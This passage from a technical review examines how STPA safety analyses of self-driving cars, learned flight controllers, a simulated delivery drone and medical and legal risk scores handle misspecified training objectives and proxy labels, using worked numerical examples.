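The merging entry is a clear case of a misspecified objective. Kou and colleagues link it to three hazards: poor lane position, too little distance to other road users and an unreasonable trajectory. They publish causes for only six of the 14 UCAs, and neither of these two is among them. They left out the rest for lack of space, so a fuller analysis may exist.

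One possible cause for the merging entry is that the developers score a trip by its average performance over time. A merge may take 10 seconds of a half-hour drive, or about half a percent of the score, so a small improvement in cruising could outweigh much worse merging. An analyst could turn this into a requirement to score merges separately.

Kou and colleagues do trace one other UCA, inaccurate prediction of lane changes, partly to an objective. One of its four causes is a loss function that gives too little weight to predicting lane changes accurately. A loss function, which is unrelated to a loss in STPA, measures how far a network's outputs are from their targets, and the network is trained to minimize it. The matching requirement is to redesign the loss function to optimize accuracy.

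This requirement adds little to the cause, and accuracy is itself a proxy. If another car changes lanes in one of every 50 recorded moments, a network that never predicts a lane change is right 98% of the time and misses every car that cuts in. A better requirement would limit missed lane changes, or those missed at short range.

Another of Kou and colleagues' requirements addresses a validator that misses conflicts between trajectories. They propose assessing risk with an algorithm trained by reinforcement learning. That algorithm would need its own reward function, which could be misspecified in the same way as the one for driving.

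Kou and colleagues conclude that their analysis traces hazards to data quality, network architecture and optimization objectives. The published tables support this unevenly, since only one of the 20 causal scenarios mentions a loss function. The researchers also did not train a driving system with the faults they list or test whether their requirements remove those faults.

### Learned perception

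Most faults that analysts find in perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into objects and positions, involve data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) identifies small prediction errors and biased training data as sources of hazards. It recommends STPA partly because the method covers both malfunctions and cases where the system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A detector that misses an unusual object is typically an example of the second.

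In a worked example by Kou and colleagues, the perception module fails to detect small obstacles on the highway, such as debris or fallen cargo. They suggest that the training data contain too few small obstacles, that people labelled them poorly, or that the network is bad at extracting the obstacles' features. They require a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and a network that handles objects at several scales.

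Poor labelling is partly a fault in the objective, because the labels are themselves a proxy. If labellers skip small debris, training penalizes the detector for reporting it. More images labelled the same way would reinforce the error.

The perception analysis does not cover how training scores different mistakes. If the score counts all missed objects equally, missing a tyre fragment in the car's own lane is penalised as much as missing a parked van on the far side of the road. More examples and better labels would not change this. Kou and colleagues raise the question of how to weight mistakes in lane-change prediction, so their method can accommodate it.

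In the running car, these errors show up in the planner, which receives a list of objects without the debris, plans as if the road were clear and drives on. An analyst who looked only at this stage would record that the planner had a wrong process model and could easily look no further.

### Stopping and moving

An objective that suits one car can fail for a fleet. In December 2025, a power blackout and a wireless disruption in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis stalled, blocking several intersections. Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026), a workshop presentation, cites this incident to argue for separate control structures for the single car and the fleet. It treats the incident as a sign that fleets are vulnerable to infrastructure failures and does not attribute it to a training objective.

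Stopping is often the cautious choice for one car that has lost its connection, but many cars stopping at once can block an ambulance. An analyst working from a diagram of a single car might never write down that context, and a developer who trained each car alone would have no reason to penalize stopping in it.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in the same city harmed a pedestrian by moving. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a human-driven car struck the pedestrian first, and the robotaxi then hit them and dragged them underneath during a later manoeuvre. A reward for staying still after anything unexpected might have helped here, but it would have encouraged the kind of standstill that blocked the intersections. An STPA team would therefore need to list UCAs for both stopping and moving off before anyone chose a reward weight for either.

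### The crash in Tempe

Researchers have published a STAMP-based analysis of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. An automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk at night, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

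*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applied eight accident analysis methods to the crash. One was CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory), which explains past accidents using the same kind of control structure as STPA. The analyses relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage because the full report was not yet available.

Most of the faults Stanton and colleagues found in their CAST analysis are missing rules or safeguards. Federal and state governments had no regulations for testing automated vehicles safely, and the industry had no standards for testing them on the road. Volvo had allowed Uber's engineers to disable the car's built-in safety system, including its emergency brake. Uber's training did not guard against that decision or against drivers using their phones. The car gave the driver no warning. Stanton and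 colleagues conclude that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback.

The CAST analysis also lists one error in the software's beliefs about its surroundings, which STPA calls the process model. The software classified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, first as an unknown object, then as a car and then as a bicycle. The analysis does not explain why the classification was wrong or what Uber had trained the classifier to do.

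According to BTW Media's later summary of the crash, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it discarded useful tracking history each time. It did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The error therefore came at least partly from a design rule for handling old tracking data. Better training might have made the classification steadier, but keeping the history would have helped even with an unsteady classifier.

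In the CAST analysis, then, the main causes are missing regulations, standards and safeguards, followed by beliefs, and training objectives are not among the causes. However, one of the main faults did stem from a human objective. Stanton and colleagues report that the engineers disabled the Volvo system because it could make the ride erratic when it detected false obstacles. The engineers were weighing needless braking against missed emergencies, as the distance term in Chae and colleagues' reward formula also does.

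In the Uber car, this trade-off was visible because someone had switched a system off. A developer could build the same preference into a learned braking system by heavily penalizing needless stops, without disabling anything. The list of control flaws that Stanton and colleagues used for CAST includes unidentified hazards, algorithms that don't enforce constraints, poor coordination, badly executed commands and missing feedback. An investigator could classify the learned braking system as an algorithm that doesn't enforce constraints, but nothing on the list would prompt them to ask for its reward function.

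## What has STPA found in learned flight controllers?

STPA studies of learned flight controllers deal mostly with the safeguards around the controller and only briefly with its training objective. Two of them still reveal a good deal about proxy objectives. One, an analysis of a planned flight test, turns four safety rules into training penalties, though no automatic system enforces those rules in flight. In the other, a simulated delivery drone got past a tree on every run in calm air but came closer to it than its safety limit allowed.

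### A neural network as wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a human pilot flies the lead aircraft along a planned route. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a second aircraft, the wingman, from some distance away into formation with the lead. Pilots call this manoeuvre a rejoin. The wingman would be either the X-62A VISTA (an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software) or a similarly equipped Learjet.

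Three safeguards protect against accidents caused by the network. The first, run-time assurance, is a separate component that checks the network's commands and changes any that would break a safety limit. Here it keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. The second, an envelope monitor, hands control to a human if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack. The X-62A has more than 200 of these limits, according to The Air Current. The third is a safety pilot on board, who can take over at any time.

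Hobbs and colleagues list five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They connect these to six hazards:

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Main automatic safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| H1: too close to another aircraft or the ground | Injury, property, aircraft | Run-time assurance |
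| H2: loss of control | Injury, property, aircraft | Envelope monitor |
| H3: leaving the allowed airspace | Injury, property, aircraft, prohibited airspace | Run-time assurance |
| H4: a manoeuvre too aggressive for the pilot or airframe | Injury, property, aircraft | Envelope monitor |
| H5: losing test data before anyone can copy it | Mission | An alert to the crew |
| H6: not carrying out the planned operations | Mission | None for a poor rejoin |

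The team wrote the paper before anyone built the system, so it contains requirements but no results from training or flight. It describes the detailed tables as work in progress.

### What the assurance component does

Hobbs and colleagues chose run-time assurance because testing alone could take hundreds of billions of hours to show that an autonomous controller is safe. Their version is a filter. At each moment it takes the network's desired command $u_{des}$ and looks for the nearest command that meets every safety constraint:

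$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u_{des} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft and $h_i$ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the lead minus the minimum allowed. $\dot h_i$ is the margin's rate of change, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of the margin per second, a wingman with 500 feet to spare could close at up to 50 feet per second, and one with 50 feet to spare at up to 5. A real margin also has to allow for speed, because an aircraft that is closing fast cannot stop instantly.

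The formula has no term for how well the flight is going, so any command that meets the constraints passes through unchanged, even if it comes from a controller trained on a badly chosen reward. Run-time assurance protects against a misspecified objective only where one of the margins covers the resulting danger.

Most of the requirements on this component follow from that role. It must correct commands that would break the minimum separation or take the aircraft out of the airspace. It must act only when necessary, and its own manoeuvres must stay within the flight envelope and the limits of the aircraft's structure and the pilot's body. If it fails, it must alert the pilot and hand over control.

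The analysis finds less obvious ways for the filter to fail. In one loss scenario, a crew member switches the filter off, then back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead for any command to be safe. The interface must therefore check the separation and warn the crew before they switch the filter back on. In another scenario, the calculation overruns its time slot and the correction comes too late. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and needless interventions.

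### Four soft constraints

Some rules did not fit this scheme. Hobbs and colleagues call them soft safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. Their main use is in training, where they steer the network toward behaviour that would be safer in a flight test.

| Soft constraint | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-nose separation | Within 500 feet of the lead, keep the wingman's nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail | Keep the wingman behind the lead |
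| Altitude stack | Within 500 feet, fly at or below the lead's altitude | Let the safety pilot see the lead |
| Smooth flight | Between 100 and 300 feet away, close at less than 10 feet per second | Avoid abrupt turns, accelerations and climbs toward the lead |
| Jet wash | Stay 50 feet from the line the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds | Avoid the disturbed air behind the lead |

Leaving these rules soft may be reasonable. Crossing the jet wash quickly may do no harm, and the pilot can sometimes safely lose sight of the lead for a few seconds. A filter that always enforced every rule could block a normal rejoin, or there might be no command that satisfied all the rules at once.

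The training penalty is therefore the only automatic protection against breaking the soft constraints. The requirements put jet wash outside the scope of the assurance component, so the filter could steer the aircraft into the wash while avoiding the geofence. The safety pilot must watch for this and decide whether to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues also require that someone tell the pilot that the filter does not enforce the soft constraints.

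The pilot's ability to catch the network's errors depends partly on the same constraints. Two of the pilot's own unsafe control actions involve losing sight of the lead, and Hobbs and colleagues trace them to tail-nose separation and the altitude stack. A network that had not learned the altitude rule could therefore climb above the lead, where the pilot can no longer see it. The filter would still enforce the minimum distance, but the pilot would be less able to act as its backup.

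Each rule is also a proxy, and some are loose. The formal version of the smooth-flight rule includes only the difference between the two aircraft's horizontal velocities, so a fast climb toward the lead does not affect it, even though the rule is meant to prevent such climbs. Staying at or below the lead's altitude is a proxy for visibility, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that in the Learjet, visibility also depends on which side the safety pilot sits.

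The jet-wash rule is the loosest, and Hobbs and colleagues call it an oversimplification that better models may replace. The wake behind an aircraft generally sinks and drifts with the wind, but the rule's zone surrounds the path the lead flew. A wingman ten seconds behind the lead and 60 feet below its track would satisfy the rule, but the wake may have sunk to that height by then.

Turning the rule into a penalty can also fail to distinguish brief crossings from loitering. If training deducts one point for every second inside the zone, ten one-second crossings lose as many points as one ten-second stay. But the rule was made soft because brief crossings may be harmless, while loitering can lead to loss of control. A penalty that grew faster the longer the wingman stayed would be closer to the rule's intended meaning. Hobbs and colleagues do not publish a reward function, so their later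 design may well have handled this.

Engineers have since trained a similar rule into agents that fly. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes X-62A tests in which learned agents practised air combat. Test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI, which develops such agents, reports that precision and safety improved immediately. If this account is right, pilots watching the aircraft noticed something missing from the objective and described it well enough for engineers to train on it.

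### Unsafe commands from the network

An appendix to the Have Leash paper lists four UCAs for the network's commands to the assurance component. Three of them could happen to any flight computer: the network sends no command because of a fault, fails to record its data, or falls out of sync with the other components.

In the remaining UCA, the network provides a command that would cause a loss of separation, a loss of control, a geofence violation or harm to the pilot or aircraft, or that would trip the envelope monitor and end the test early. Hobbs and colleagues give one possible cause, training that does not consider safety constraints. They require that the network "shall be trained with penalties" for breaking the soft constraints and envelope limits, "and/or" trained with run-time assurance switched on.

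This is one of the few cases in the STPA literature where an unsafe control action (UCA) leads to a requirement on a flight controller's objective. It also answers the worry that an analysis can't reach the training objective if its control structure omits the developer, since the team did so in step four. The result is limited, though, because the cause they identified covers constraints left out of training but not constraints represented badly, such as a jet-wash zone in the wrong place.

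The "and/or" also leaves a gap, because a developer could satisfy the requirement by training with run-time assurance and no penalties. The assurance component does not cover the soft constraints, so training would not teach the network to meet them, and nothing automatic would enforce them in flight. A network trained this way may also come to depend on the assurance component. The test plan would compare networks trained with and without it.

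The UCA also has no real context. It describes an unsafe command by its result, a description that would fit any controller. A trainer would learn more from a UCA such as turning toward the lead while the lead turns toward the wingman. Part of the difficulty is that such a network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands continuously, so "not provided" in the Have Leash tables means that the network has stopped sending commands. The more worrying case is usually a network that keeps sending commands but never commands the turn it should.

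Cofer (2023) describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network that researchers analysed with formal verification, which uses mathematics to cover whole ranges of inputs instead of samples. The network's aircraft always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction and were dangerously close, but it did not always turn away when another aircraft was approaching and already at the minimum distance. An analyst could have asked for that check directly by treating the missing turn as a "not provided" unsafe control action (UCA), with the positions and directions of both aircraft as its context.

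### Where training is missing from the diagram

The four main parts of the Have Leash control structure are a ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft. Within the wingman, it lists 17 signals among the network, the safeguards, the crew and the airframe. None is a reward, and the structure includes no developer or training process. The nearest item is "NNCS settings", a signal the pilot or engineer can send to the neural network control system. The paper separately diagrams reinforcement learning, with a reward going to the agent, but the team did not look for unsafe control actions (UCAs) in that loop.

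Some of the team's design choices affect the objective. For instance, they suggest ending a training episode whenever the aircraft trips the envelope monitor. Suppose the network loses one point per second until it reaches formation, and a rejoin takes 60 seconds. It would then lose 5 points instead of 60 by tripping the monitor after 5 seconds. If the required penalty for breaking envelope limits were less than 55 points, training would favour ending the flight early, which is hazard H6.

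An STPA analysis elsewhere in aerospace includes the missing training loop. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) studied a tool at the Aerospace Corporation that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers. In one of the 13 control loops, the model developer is the controller, the tuning criteria are the control action and the training results are the feedback. They connect this loop to a specific hazard, too many false alarms.

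With a similar loop in the Have Leash diagram, an analyst could write:

> The developer provides a jet-wash penalty that assumes the wake stays at the lead's altitude, while training a wingman that will approach from behind and below. [H2]

A suitable requirement would be to compare the penalty zone with measured or simulated wakes before training begins.

### From analysis to flight

At least one team has applied STPA to a learned controller just before it flew. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft flown in July 2023 by agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. The analysis took 11 days over three sessions and focused on how people would run the test. The team treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would be sufficient.

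They found three weaknesses:

- **Command limiters:** these clipped each command to a permitted range but did not check combinations of commands or their history. Growing oscillations were possible while every single command stayed within its limits.
- **Automatic shut-off:** its altitude and airspeed limits were hard to change, so the team could not test it without flying to the real limits.
- **Pilot display:** the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control.

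The black-box assumption helps when objectives are misspecified. A safeguard that can handle any command will also handle the commands that a bad reward produces, so the analysts do not have to find the fault in the reward first. For example, a reward for accurate flying with no penalty for jerky control could encourage the rapid reversals described in the oscillation finding, and the team identified that danger without looking at any reward.

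The analysis gives the agents' trainers almost nothing they can use. Bowers and Thomas list training in simulation as a safeguard, since the agents learned to stay within limits, but they do not examine it as a source of hazards. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes, which probably made the objective harder to question. The design was already fixed, so some problems needed what Bowers and Thomas call band-aids, and they recommend starting STPA during design.

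Run-time assurance of roughly the kind planned for Have Leash has also flown. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, usually a level 180-degree turn, and measures how close that would bring it to a limit. It then blends two commands:

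$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

where $h$ is the predicted margin and $\beta$ sets how sharply the system steps in. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit it is 1 and the backup command takes over completely.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In others, the pilot repeatedly turned toward a geofence without crossing it. The force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the system's simplified model did not match the aircraft's real response.

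These pilots were trying to break the limits, so they were a fairly demanding stand-in for a controller with a bad objective. However, a network could reverse its commands faster than a human pilot. Even with human pilots, the aircraft bobbed up and down near the floor as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The flights also covered only part of Have Leash, since Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work and none of their limits corresponds to a soft constraint.

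Learned agents have also flown the X-62A in practice dogfights, and according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the safety pilots never had to activate the safety switch. This is good evidence against the idea that the agents often created obvious danger, but weaker evidence that they followed rules like the soft constraints, because a pilot may reasonably tolerate a brief breach.

### A delivery drone in simulation

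Senczyszyn and colleagues examined the learned controller itself. Their drone, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, must carry a package through a forest and deliver it within 0.5 metres of a target, while staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and flying no faster than 15 metres per second. The losses are injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The hazards are breaking the minimum separation (H-1), not reaching the target (H-2) and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre (H-3).

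RL-STPA replaces the control structure with three mission phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The team trained one network for the whole mission, then tested it on separate phases. They published results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a point on the other side.

The UCA table treats "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action. The network might fail to provide it near an obstacle (UCA-1), provide it with no obstacle present (UCA-2), provide it too late (UCA-3) or provide too little of it (UCA-4). The drone has no such command, so the UCAs describe its behaviour.

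Replacing the diagram also leaves out people and safeguards. The list of losses includes injury, but the model includes nobody who can stop the flight. One system constraint requires something to detect a breach of separation and prevent a collision, but the mission phases don't include the component that would do this.

### What 20 runs can show

The main experiment measured how often the drone got past a single tree as the wind increased. Senczyszyn and colleagues report 20 runs in calm air and 20 in medium wind, and the other percentages fit the same number. The last column below gives the range of true success rates that would be consistent with each result, at the usual 95% confidence level:

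| Wind speed | Successful runs | Range consistent with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |

The drop between winds of 4.5 and 9 metres per second is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment does not show a difference between calm air and 4.5 metres per second, or between 9 and 18. The strongest wind was faster than the drone's permitted top speed, so some failures in that wind may be due more to the limits of the aircraft than to those of its training.

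Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of safety, because 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in six. To show with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than once in 100 runs, the team would need about 300 runs without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 would take about 3,000. That should be feasible in a simulator, given that the initial training took 20 million time steps.

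The small experiment found a serious weakness in the drone's training, which had not prepared it for wind. With three trees instead of one, the drone's success rate in calm air fell to 90%, and it violated the minimum separation several times. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to UCA-4, avoidance of the wrong strength. UCA-4 describes the failures more than it explains them, so their later remark that training included too little disturbance is more useful.

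### Successful runs that broke the safety limit

The most important result is that the drone broke the minimum separation in the easiest test, in calm air with one tree, even though every run succeeded. Senczyszyn and colleagues don't say in how many runs this happened or how close the drone came, but they note that it did not lead to a loss.

Breaching the minimum distance is hazard H-1 even without a collision. Designers set that distance because real flights include gusts, sensor errors and moving branches. It should be easiest to keep in a calm simulation, which has none of these. A drone that reaches the far side gets the same success score whether it skims the trunk or leaves plenty of room.

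The thin margin may also help explain the failures in wind. If the drone already passes very near the tree, a modest gust could push it into the trunk. The published results do not test this explanation, but if it is right, measuring separation in calm air would have revealed a risk that the success rate could not.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent is safe to deploy around fixed-size obstacles in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to accept by their own criteria, because the drone broke their first system-level constraint in calm air and one run in 20 failed at the highest approved wind speed. Their conclusion seems to rest on the success rate, although they listed loss of separation as the first hazard.

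Their training objective may have had the same gap. They do not give the reward function, but they describe it as covering mission objectives and basic safety constraints, and they derived it from two earlier studies of landing. After the tests, they changed the reward function to penalize breaches of the minimum separation. This suggests the original either omitted separation or gave it too little weight, though a network can also fail to learn a rule that is correctly specified in the reward.

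For the tests themselves, the team scored separation with a formula:

$$\text{Penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{thresh} - d_{lidar}}{d_{thresh}}$$

where $d_{thresh}$ is the minimum separation and $d_{lidar}$ is the distance measured by the drone's laser sensor. At 0.25 metres the score is zero, at half that distance it is −2.5, and at contact it is −5. The formula presumably applies only inside the limit, since at 1 metre it would otherwise award a bonus of 15 points. It also depends on what the sensor detects. If the laser missed a thin branch, the drone could hit it without any penalty, whereas a simulator can supply the true distance.

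### After retraining

Besides changing the reward, the team added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps. They left the results out of their paper for lack of space, but in an earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate in wind from 55% to 95%.

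This is the best evidence in either study that an STPA-style analysis can improve a learned flight controller. However, the slides omit the number of runs and the separation after retraining. A higher success rate does not show that the hazard is gone, because the drone had already succeeded on every run while breaking the limit. It also does not show whether the new penalty worked, since the slides attribute the improvement to the added wind.

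The slides and the paper also disagree about whether the original drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline test. According to the slides it did, but the paper reports that it did not. The two accounts may describe different trained versions. The paper is probably more reliable, because it is later and more detailed and gives the breaches as the reason for changing the reward.

Retraining may also invalidate an analysis. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes engineers who developed, debugged and tested updates to the aircraft's agents in hours, then installed them in the field. The XQ-58A analysis could remain valid after such an update because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about how the agent would behave. The drone results apply only to the network that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested. A team could rerun the simulations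 overnight, but would still have to divide the mission into phases and interpret the flight paths by hand.

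## What has STPA found in medical and other decision systems?

STPA studies of medical and legal decision systems come closer to analyzing the training objective than most studies of vehicles and aircraft, because more of them include the developer in the control structure. They name a badly designed reward in a planned insulin pump and question the target of a score that US pharmacists use. But most of these entries are only a line long, and in the clearest case other researchers had already found the fault.

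Many of these systems only produce a score, and a doctor, pharmacist or judge decides what to do with it. Developers usually train such systems on labels from past records, so the proxy objective is a label rather than a reward.

### An insulin pump with two boundaries

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE, their guideline for applying STPA to AI, through three case studies: an insulin pump in Canada, a sepsis warning system in a Dutch hospital, and an image generator that artists use for storyboards. The pump is a research project in which a reinforcement-learning agent would set the doses for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's glucose and injects insulin automatically. The agent would fit the dose to each patient, because standard doses may not suit people with other illnesses or from minority groups, whom clinical trials often exclude.

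The team analysed the pump within several system boundaries. Two of them treat the reward very differently:

| | Device in operation | Design of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is in control | The agent, the pump and the glucose monitor | The developer, with advice from a doctor |
| Control actions | Set the dose, set the delivery time, deliver insulin, monitor glucose | Specify the reward, build the training environment, choose the inputs, tune the settings, decide when and how to evaluate |
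| Hazards | A dose larger or smaller than the patient needs | The same, in simulation |
| Where the reward appears | In one of seven loss scenarios | In the developer's control actions |

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs) for the device in operation, such as the agent setting too large a dose. Five of the seven loss scenarios concern the pump or the glucose monitor, for example a damaged tube or a sensor that takes readings too rarely. The other two are poor design and training of the algorithm and "improper design of the reward function". They don't explain what might be improper about the reward function, and their diagram includes nobody who could correct it.

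In one of the design analysis's loss scenarios, the reward favours short-term drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health. Suppose the reward counts only how far glucose falls in the hour after a dose, although insulin keeps working for several hours. For a patient at 10 millimoles per litre, a small dose might lower glucose by 2 in the first hour and 4 in total, while a large dose might lower it by 3 in the first hour and 7 in total. The large dose scores better but leaves the patient at 3, below the level of 3.9 that doctors usually treat as low blood sugar.

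An analyst studying the device in operation could find the same fault by asking why the agent set too large a dose. The design boundary makes the fault easier to fix, because the diagram includes both the developer and the doctor. PHASE stops before deriving requirements, but a suitable one would have the doctor rank some pairs of glucose records and the developer check, before training, that the reward ranks them the same way.

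The boundary also affected what the team found about fairness. In the design analysis, they list a training environment that leaves out underrepresented patients, but for the device in operation, they report no UCAs directly related to social or ethical risks. A main reason for building the agent was to improve dosing for people whom trials exclude, so an analysis of the device alone could have missed a failure to do so.

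This is fairly good evidence that the boundary matters, but weaker evidence that STPA leads analysts to examine the reward. One of the three analysts had developed reinforcement-learning algorithms for insulin injection and presumably already knew that rewards can go wrong. The team also did not train an agent on a faulty reward, which other researchers have done with simulated patients.

PHASE classifies the reward inconsistently. Its definition of a process model includes the controller's objective, but the main text describes an agent's reward model as its control algorithm, and the design analysis treats the reward as a control action by the developer. Analysts following the guideline could therefore classify the same fault in three different ways.

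Some newer work on medical devices that use machine learning focuses on security instead. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models and databases of known vulnerabilities to list ways of attacking such devices. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) mentions Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA but excludes failures in the machine-learning life cycle. A falsified glucose reading and a bad reward function can both cause an overdose, but this kind of security analysis would probably find only the falsified reading.

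### Warning of sepsis before a doctor suspects it

The Dutch system predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that premature babies can develop after their first week. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and blood tests often confirm it only when it is well advanced. The model is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. At the time of the study, it ran in the background for research, and doctors did not use its output.

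One hazard in the data analysis is that the training set contains features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An order for a blood culture, for example, would strongly predict a later sepsis diagnosis, so training would give it a large weight, but it would come too late to be useful. Suppose the model flags 90 of 100 babies with sepsis, 60 of them only after a doctor has ordered the test. It would catch 90% of cases in the hospital's records but give an early warning in only 30%.

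Even if every label in that training set is correct, training scores the model on whether it agrees with the diagnosis, while the hospital wants early warnings. A developer could remove the features that depend on a doctor's suspicion, or count only the warnings that come before a doctor acts. The second option is probably safer, because it would also expose features that appear late and that nobody thought to remove.

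The scenario about tuning for aggregate accuracy is in the model development analysis. Rismani and colleagues write that such tuning could produce a model that is poor at early detection or unfair to some groups of patients. They do not say that the Dutch team tuned its model this way.

The problem is that accuracy counts a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad. Take 100 babies, five of whom have sepsis, and two possible settings for the model:

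| Setting | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about alarms | 2 | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 4 | 1 | 10 | 89% |

The cautious setting is more accurate. The quick setting catches two more cases but also gives eight more false alarms, so it is better if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would surely say that it is, since Rismani and colleagues report that 39% of neonatal sepsis cases in high-income countries end in significant disability or death. But false alarms can lead to needless antibiotics, and according to the clinical analysis, doctors who get too many alarms may ignore them or switch them off. The developer therefore needs to ask doctors how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm before tuning starts. Many of the loss scenarios in this part of the study involve developers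 who made choices without timely advice from clinicians.

The storyboarding study describes a similar problem with filters, which are classifiers that block unsuitable prompts and images. In one loss scenario, a team reuses filter thresholds that may have suited a different product. A label such as "adult content" is a proxy for harm, and how good a proxy it is depends on who uses the images and for what. A strict threshold might suit a children's app but block a film-maker's legitimate work.

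### What the COMPAS example leaves out

PHASE uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as a running example to explain its steps. US judges have used COMPAS scores in criminal cases. Court and police records cannot show every new offence, so developers of such programs usually have to use a recorded event, such as a new arrest, as a proxy for reoffending.

The COMPAS example does not address whether rearrest is a good substitute for recidivism. An analyst could put that problem under either of two hazards it lists, that the data are "low-quality in terms of validity/correctness" or that the model cannot predict recidivism accurately. But the example develops only one control action in detail, a judge entering data into the program. In its loss scenarios, judges do not know what data the program needs, or the software cannot take in all the data or gives no feedback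 on their quality. Fixing all of these problems would not change the use of rearrest as the label.

The omission matters because arrests depend on policing as well as on crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a person there is more likely to be arrested than someone elsewhere who commits the same offence. A model trained on arrests will then give the first person a higher score, and later arrest records will seem to confirm it.

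This is a short teaching example, and it would be unfair to expect a full analysis of COMPAS. But beginners are most likely to copy this part of the guideline, and one of the best-known objections to scores of this kind is that arrest is not the same as offending.

Labels are harder to check than rewards. An analyst can find the flaw in Chae and colleagues' braking formula with a line of algebra, because the formula gives the value of each outcome. Arrest records used as labels have no such formula, and their errors come from decisions that police officers made years earlier. The test data usually contain the same errors as the training data, so the analyst needs another measure of the outcome, such as a survey of self-reported offences.

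### Prescription monitoring

US states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which track prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Many of these programmes give each patient a machine-learned risk score, which doctors and pharmacists check before they prescribe or dispense. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a notional version of this score in a two-week sprint. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer account.

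Jatho and colleagues' main finding is a mismatch between the scores' goal and their target. States adopted the scores largely to prevent overdoses and opioid addiction, but they say the target is to minimize drug diversion. Diversion is the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Minimizing it works as a proxy only if less diversion means fewer deaths.

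The control loops show how a high score could lead to harm. A doctor sees the score and refuses a prescription. The patient, still in pain or dependent on the drug, may turn to illegal opioids of unknown strength. Diversion of prescription drugs falls, but the patient's risk of overdose rises. The programmes also score each doctor's patients as a group, so a doctor may drop a risky patient to protect their own record.

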